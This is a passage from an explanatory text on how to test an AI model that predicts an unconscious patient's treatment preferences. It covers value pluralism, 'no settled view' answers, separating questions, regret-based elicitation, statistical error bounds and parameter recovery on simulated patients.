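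If Chang is right, there may be no correct prediction before Ana commits. Queloz suggests that deciding can instead feel like discovering something about oneself, although what a person discovers may become definite only as they decide. On both accounts, a predictor that names a plan may be settling something that only Ana can settle.

Queloz also questions whether we should expect truths about values to fit together as truths about geography do. If Paris is west of Prague, Prague must be east of Paris, so when two geographical claims conflict, at least one is false, and known facts can help us work out missing ones. *Value pluralists* believe in several distinct values, such as honesty and kindness, that can conflict and have no common unit. On their view, Ana may be right that honesty requires her to tell her daughter the prognosis and also right that kindness requires her to keep quiet.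 After choosing one, she may reasonably regret giving up the other.

If pluralists are right, removing conflicts can make a description of someone's values less accurate. Queloz gives the example of researchers who used a language model to extract requirements about what people ought to do, then filtered them for consistency. A predictor of Ana's values could go wrong in the same way by dropping her belief about kindness because it conflicts with her belief about honesty. The complete coherence of the predictor's description would then be evidence that it misrepresents her values.

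This argument assumes pluralism, which utilitarians reject because they think there is ultimately only one value. It also applies more to Ana's evaluations than to her final choices. She could feel torn between honesty and kindness in every case and still rank her options transitively. A predictor whose output never shows a conflict between her values is therefore more suspect than one whose predicted choices pass a transitivity check.

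### Letting a battery record "no settled view"

For each pair of plans, the tester should let the predictor say that Ana prefers the first, prefers the second, considers them equally good, or has no settled view. The rules then need some changes:

- Ana's strict preferences must still be transitive.
- If she considers X and Y equally good, any improvement to X must make her prefer it.
- If she has no settled view on X and Y, a small improvement to X may or may not settle the question.
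- If she has no settled view on X and Y or on Y and Z, she may still prefer X to Z.

Allowing "equally good" and "no settled view" as answers doesn't make the test easier for a predictor that answers at random. If the tester counts them as one answer, each pair has three possible answers, and five plans have 59,049 answer patterns, of which 4,231 satisfy the first rule. A random predictor would pass 7.2% of the time, compared with 11.7% when it had to choose a plan from every pair. But a predictor that always answered "no settled view" would pass every time. The battery therefore needs some questions whose answers follow from Ana's known answers. For instance, she prefers (10, 2) to (6, 5), so "no settled view" would be wrong for (10, 3) and (6, 5).

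Current evidence suggests this is difficult for language models. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models partial information about preferences and asked questions that this information didn't always settle. When the models had to compare two groups of items and neither group was clearly better, they almost always chose the group with the highest-ranked item, even if the other group had 20 items and the chosen group had one. They seldom mentioned that this was an assumption. Offering "not enough information" as an answer improved Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on one task, but led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose that answer even when the information was sufficient.

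*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and models decided which of two patients should receive a kidney. When flipping a coin was an option, people often chose it and the models rarely did. The researchers then trained four smaller models on decisions by 132 people. These models began to choose the coin, but in over 60% of the cases where they did, the person had chosen a patient. They also missed over 75% of the cases where the person had chosen the coin. Some of these errors may reflect disagreement between people, because the models saw descriptions of the two patients but not of the person deciding.

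A coin flip is also an ambiguous answer. The person may think the patients have equal claims, have no settled view, or want to avoid responsibility for the choice. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) notes that earlier research of this kind focused on strict preferences, so little older data could separate these possibilities.

The predictor also needs an output for when it can't determine what Ana thinks, distinct from a finding that she has no settled view. If it can't determine her view, the doctors should look for more evidence about her. If there is good reason to believe that she has no settled view, more evidence of that kind won't help them choose. They could then consider other things, such as which plan her daughter could manage, but they should record the decision as their own, not as what Ana would have chosen.

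## Choosing evidence that separates the remaining profiles

If Ana does have a settled view that the tester hasn't found, more evidence about her can help, provided the profiles in the identified set don't all predict the same evidence. A *separating question* is one that two of those profiles answer differently. Finding and using one takes four steps:

1. List rival profiles that fit everything known so far, including some that break the assumed formula.
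2. Find a question that they answer differently.
3. Get the answer from Ana, or from a record of hers that the predictor has never seen.
4. Recompute the identified set, and repeat if the doctors' decision is still open.

Suppose Ana is awake and can answer. Her weight on length of life lies between 0.429 and 0.5. The plans (8, 3) and (4, 6.4) tie at a weight of 0.459, so if she picks (8, 3), her weight is above 0.459, and if she picks (4, 6.4), it is below. Either answer removes roughly half of the range.

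The choice between (9, 1) and (5, 5) tests the formula. Every weight in the range favours (5, 5), so no weight would fit her answers if she picked (9, 1). If she picks (5, 5), the range stays the same, but her answer excludes the earlier rival profile with *w* = 0.45 and *k* = −0.03, in which length and independence don't simply add up. A milder version with *k* = −0.01 would still fit. A tester who listed only different weights in step 1 would have had no reason to ask this question.

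Choosing (9, 1) wouldn't show what was wrong with the formula. Ana's values for the two attributes might not be additive, or they might be additive but with some points worth more than others. Another set of questions tests additivity alone. Ana already prefers (10, 2) to (6, 5). Suppose she also prefers (6, 4) to (8, 2). If her values are additive, she must then prefer (10, 4) to (8, 5), whatever each point is worth, because the values of 6 points of length and 2 points of independence cancel when we add the two comparisons. If she prefers (8, 5), her values are not additive.

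### Why the predictor can't supply the missing answer

The predictor can always answer the separating question, but its answer may reflect only its own assumption about Ana's weight. Suppose it has learned Ana's two known answers and, with nothing else to go on, has assumed a weight of 0.47. It will pick (8, 3) over (4, 6.4), and the tester will rule out every weight below 0.459, even if Ana's real weight is 0.44. Further questions will narrow the range around 0.47, and all the answers will be consistent.

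In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied how language models fill such gaps. They constructed users whose past choices always paired a value with a superficial feature. For example, a user might always prefer an AI assistant that avoids harm and writes formally to one that is fair and writes informally. The researchers then swapped the features, so the model had to predict whether this user would choose an informal assistant that avoids harm or a formal one that is fair. The first prediction fits the user's past preference for avoiding harm, while the second fits their past preference for formal writing.

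The study paired 11 values with 20 features that crowdworkers had rated as shallow. The values came from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of moral duties and the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. The choices were set in eight fields, including healthcare and finance. For each of 400 combinations, a model saw 5, 20 or 40 past choices and then one test choice. Nine models gave 104,725 usable answers.

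On average, the models followed the value in only 30% of cases. All nine were below 50%, ranging from 23% to 40%.

| Condition | Predictions that followed the value |
|---|---|
| 5 past choices | 31% |
| 20 past choices | 30% |
| 40 past choices | 30% |
| Model told to follow the deeper value | 33% |
| Model told to reason step by step | 25% |

Larger models did no better than smaller ones from the same family. Results varied more with the user's value. When that value was tradition, the models followed it 51% of the time.

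Extra examples made no difference because they were all ambiguous in the same way. After 40 choices, as after five, the user might have cared about avoiding harm or about formal writing. Which explanation a model favored depended on its own tendencies, and these were similar across models. Two models gave the same answer 74% of the time on average, so a second model's agreement would be weak evidence about the user.

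The same thing could happen with Ana's records. If she always chose the more independent option, and a doctor she had known for years always offered it, a love of independence and a liking for familiar doctors would explain her choices equally well. A predictor could adopt either explanation and pass a consistency battery. To separate the two, the tester needs to know what she would choose if a stranger offered the more independent plan and her own doctor offered the other.

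The users were invented, and nothing in their past choices determined what they would do next, so the 30% figure doesn't mean the models were wrong about 70% of them. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that following the value is not always the reasonable prediction. The result is harder to excuse when the models were told to follow the deeper value, because they still did so only a third of the time.

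In a related task, people who were told which value a user preferred picked the expected option in 91% of 200 trials. But they didn't have to work out the value from ambiguous choices, and the models also did well when they were told the value.

The design limits what the results show about a predictor for a real patient. The value and the feature always coincided, while real records usually contain some exceptions. The models also learned about each user only from examples in the prompt, so a model trained further on someone's writings might behave differently. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may have other tendencies, but they would still have to guess if the examples fitted both explanations.

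### Which question to ask next

When several questions would separate the remaining profiles, the tester can choose the one that should narrow the identified set most or the one that best protects the doctors from a bad decision.

To calculate the expected narrowing, the tester must assume how likely each answer is. If every weight in Ana's range is equally likely, asking about (8, 3) and (4, 6.4) leaves 51% of the range on average. Asking about (9, 2) and (1.5, 8.5), which tie at a weight of 0.464, the midpoint of the range, leaves 50%, so it is slightly better by this rule.

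The other rule uses regret, the value lost by not choosing the best option. Suppose the doctors must choose between (8, 3) and (4, 6.4) for Ana. They could lose up to 0.23 points by picking (8, 3), if her weight is 0.429, or up to 0.30 by picking (4, 6.4), if her weight is 0.5. Asking her which of these two plans she prefers removes the risk. The midpoint question might not, because if she preferred (1.5, 8.5), her weight could still be on either side of 0.459, and the doctors wouldn't know which plan was better. They could then pick (4, 6.4) and lose at most 0.04 points, which they might accept.

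*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) compared similar rules in simulations. It used 20 planning problems, each with 50 unknown numbers describing how much a simulated user valued different actions in different situations. Each question was whether one of these numbers was above the middle of its remaining range. One strategy always selected the number with the widest range. The other favoured numbers that mattered to the current best plan or to the rival plan that could beat it by the most.

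Choosing questions by the widest range reduced the total uncertainty to 15.6% of its original level, while choosing them by regret left 67.8%. Yet choosing by regret led more quickly to a plan that was certain to be best, with fewer than 100 questions on average. Those questions skipped most of the numbers, because they made no difference to the choice of plan.

Regret is therefore the better guide when the doctors know which decision they face. If they want to use Ana's profile for unforeseen decisions, narrowing the whole range is safer, because the uncertainty that the regret strategy leaves could matter later. The tester can also use regret to decide when to stop. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) explains that questioning can end when the largest possible loss is acceptable or when further questions would be too burdensome.

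Both calculations, as described, assume that Ana never answers by mistake. *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (2015) criticises regret-based methods for this, because one wrong answer can permanently remove the person's real profile. A tester can instead give each profile a probability and adjust it after every answer. If Ana's answers are right 90% of the time and she picks (8, 3), the chance that her weight is above 0.459 rises from 57% to 92%, and the lower weights remain possible. *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (2020) combines this approach with regret by choosing questions according to the average loss under the current probabilities. The tester has to start with probabilities for the profiles and for mistakes, and poor estimates could mislead the doctors.

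### How many fresh answers are enough

Separating questions narrow down Ana's values, but they are unsuitable for measuring how often the predictor is wrong about her, because the tester picks them for being hard to predict. To measure that, the tester needs a different set of questions, drawn at random from the kind the predictor will have to answer.

Suppose the predictor gets all 30 of Ana's fresh answers right. If its true error rate were *p*, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*)³⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 9.5%. So the test makes an error rate above roughly 10% implausible, but it can't rule out 5%. When the predictor makes no errors, this upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of answers.

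| Fresh answers, all predicted correctly | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A single mistake in 30 would raise the limit to about 15%.

These limits apply only to questions like the ones in the sample. Thirty correct predictions about physiotherapy and home help put no limit on the error rate for questions about major surgery. The calculation also treats the answers as independent, so 30 versions of the same question would be much weaker evidence than 30 different ones.

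A perfect score may not even show that the predictor has learned anything about Ana. If she agrees with the average patient on 95% of ordinary questions, a predictor that always gives the average patient's answer will get all 30 right about 21% of the time.

He and colleagues used a model to predict individual annotators' ratings of chatbot answers from their past judgements. When they gave the model another annotator's judgements instead, accuracy fell by 2.8 percentage points on one task and 4.4 on the other, so the personal examples did contain information about the person. But predictions based on an annotator's own judgements were not detectably better than always giving that annotator's most common answer.

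On items where the annotator disagreed with the majority, the predictions matched the annotator 37% of the time on one task and 36% on the other. Predicting the majority view would have scored zero on these items, but guessing at random among the three possible answers would have matched about a third of them. A test of Ana's predictor should include the same comparisons, because otherwise a modest success could be mistaken for knowledge of her.

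The fresh answers must also be new to the predictor. If developers hold back the letter in which Ana refused an operation but include a later one in which she mentions refusing it, the predictor can copy the answer.

### Testing the procedure on people with known values

Nobody knows Ana's true profile, so the tester can't check directly whether the whole procedure finds it. The tester can instead invent patients with known profiles, simulate their letters and answers, and check whether the whole procedure recovers the profiles from these alone. Researchers who fit models to behaviour call this *parameter recovery*.

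For Ana's predictor, the tester could plant several kinds of patient:

| Planted patient | What the procedure should return |
|---|---|
| Fixed weight of 0.45 on length | A narrow range that includes 0.45 |
| *w* = 0.45 and *k* = −0.03 | A warning that no fixed weight fits |
| Equal weights, but fear doubles the weight on independence in every judgement | A weight of 0.5 |
| No settled view on close choices | "No settled view" on those choices |

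The procedure would return a weight of about 0.33 for the frightened patient, because that weight matches the patient's answers. The other patients could reveal mistakes that the tester can fix, such as a predictor always assigning a preference to the patient who has no settled view.

Nowak (2026) reports a large test of this kind in *AllotNet*. AllotNet is a small model designed to learn how people decide who should receive humanitarian aid first. Nowak wrote down the values of an artificial population before training the model and hid them from the model. The population contained eight moral types, each with its own weights on seven criteria, and produced about 98 million usable choices.

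The model recovered the population's overall ranking of the seven criteria perfectly, but it was less successful at sorting the simulated participants into the eight types. It scored 0.671 on the adjusted Rand index, where 0 is the score expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. The model put about 83.5% of participants in a group where their own type was the most common. A method can therefore get a population's priorities exactly right and still misplace many individuals, which is the more serious error for anyone who wants to know about Ana.

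Even the successful part of this test was easier than working with real people. AllotNet scores options mainly by adding up weighted criteria and assumes a standard kind of random variation in choices. The program that generated the choices worked the same way. The test therefore shows that the method can recover weights when people decide like this, but not that they do. The planted types also differed in habits, such as how often they skipped questions, which the model could use to tell them apart. Real people with different values may not differ in these habits.

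Nowak acknowledges several of these limits. The work is a single-author preprint, the model has not been trained on real data, and the planned study will collect far fewer choices than the simulation. To learn something useful about a predictor for real patients, a tester should plant profiles that do not follow the assumed formula and give the procedure only as many letters and answers as a real patient would provide.

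### What reasons and response times can add

Some profiles lead to the same verdict in every case, so the tester needs evidence other than choices to separate them. The most obvious is the reason Ana gives. If she says she owes her daughter the truth, this favours the duty profile over the outcome profile, provided her explanation describes what actually led to her judgement.

That assumption is often doubtful. In a study by He and colleagues, annotators' spoken explanations raised the average accuracy of predictions from 48.9% to 50.5% on one task and from 50.1% to 53.7% on the other. But the annotators gave these explanations after they had finished, while watching a replay of their own work, and the researchers warn that the annotators may partly have been rationalising. An explanation can also help predict a person's answers without being the real cause of them.

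A tester can check some of the reasons a person gives by asking what they would choose if the reason no longer applied. Suppose Ana says she refuses an operation because her daughter would have to look after her. The tester can ask what she would choose if a professional carer did all the work. If she still refuses, concern for her daughter doesn't fully explain her choice. Such questions can't separate two profiles that predict the same choice in every case.

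People may also care about things they can't put into words. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 317 million judgements from seven fields, including which papers won prizes and which stories readers voted for. They compared models trained directly on the texts and judgements with models that could use only explicit criteria, written as descriptions or computer programs. Explicit criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, but less in fields such as creative writing and peer review.

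The study measured preferences that groups share and did not separate personal taste from noise, so we can't use its percentages to estimate how much of Ana's values she could explain. Still, it gives a reason not to dismiss a steady preference just because she can't justify it, and it suggests that a profile built only from her stated reasons could be incomplete.

Response times might show how strong a preference is, which the choice alone does not. If people take longer when two options are close in value, a long pause before choosing between (8, 3) and (4, 6.4) suggests that Ana's weight is near the tie at 0.459, whichever plan she picks. A quick choice suggests that it is further away.

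To use response times this way, the tester has to assume that they have a stable relationship to the difference in value, after allowing for reading time and Ana's tiredness. She might also pause because a question is upsetting, or answer quickly because she has thought about it before. The tester can't use response times to distinguish fear from a strong value, since either could make Ana refuse an operation at once. Response times are even harder to interpret for considered judgements, where the tester has encouraged her to take her time.

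In the study by He and colleagues, adding records of clicks and viewing times often made the model's predictions worse. Average accuracy fell from 48.9% to 45.7% on one task and from 50.1% to 49.2% on the other. The researchers gave the model detailed logs of individual actions, and they note that simpler summaries, such as the total time spent on each part, might work better. Until someone shows that they do for a particular kind of decision, a tester should treat response times as a reason to ask another question, not as a measurement of Ana's values.

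### When nobody can ask the person

If Ana remains unconscious, the best substitute for a new answer is a decision she made while she was well. Developers should set aside some of her records before they adapt the predictor, because they can't easily remove the records' influence on it later.

An old decision is usually less precise evidence than an answer to a prepared question. Suppose a letter that the predictor has never seen shows that Ana refused to move closer to a hospital. The move would have cost her 3 points of independence. If she believed it would add 3.5 points of length, her refusal means her weight on length is below 0.462, which removes about half of the remaining range. If she believed it would add only 2 points, her refusal shows only that her weight is below 0.6, which the tester already knew. The letter is useful only if it gives some idea of how much length she expected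 to gain.

Relatives and friends may remember other decisions Ana made. The tester should ask them what she did and what she knew at the time, before showing them the prediction. Their opinions about what she would want now are also evidence, but may reflect their own wishes more than hers.

If none of this separates the remaining profiles, the tester should give the doctors the whole range and tell them which plans it supports. When the profiles disagree, as they do about (8, 3) and (4, 6.4), the doctors could choose the plan with the smaller possible loss, which is (8, 3), with a risk of 0.23 points instead of 0.30. This difference is too small to count for much, especially as it depends on the weighted formula. A plan that let them change course if Ana woke up might be better than either. The doctors should record whichever plan they choose as their own decision.

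Many patients could answer such questions before they lose the capacity to decide. A clinic that knows a patient is at risk of a stroke could ask about a few trade-offs that the patient's doctors may later face, and use the earlier answers to choose each new question. It should also withhold some of the answers from the developers so that a tester can check the predictor against them.
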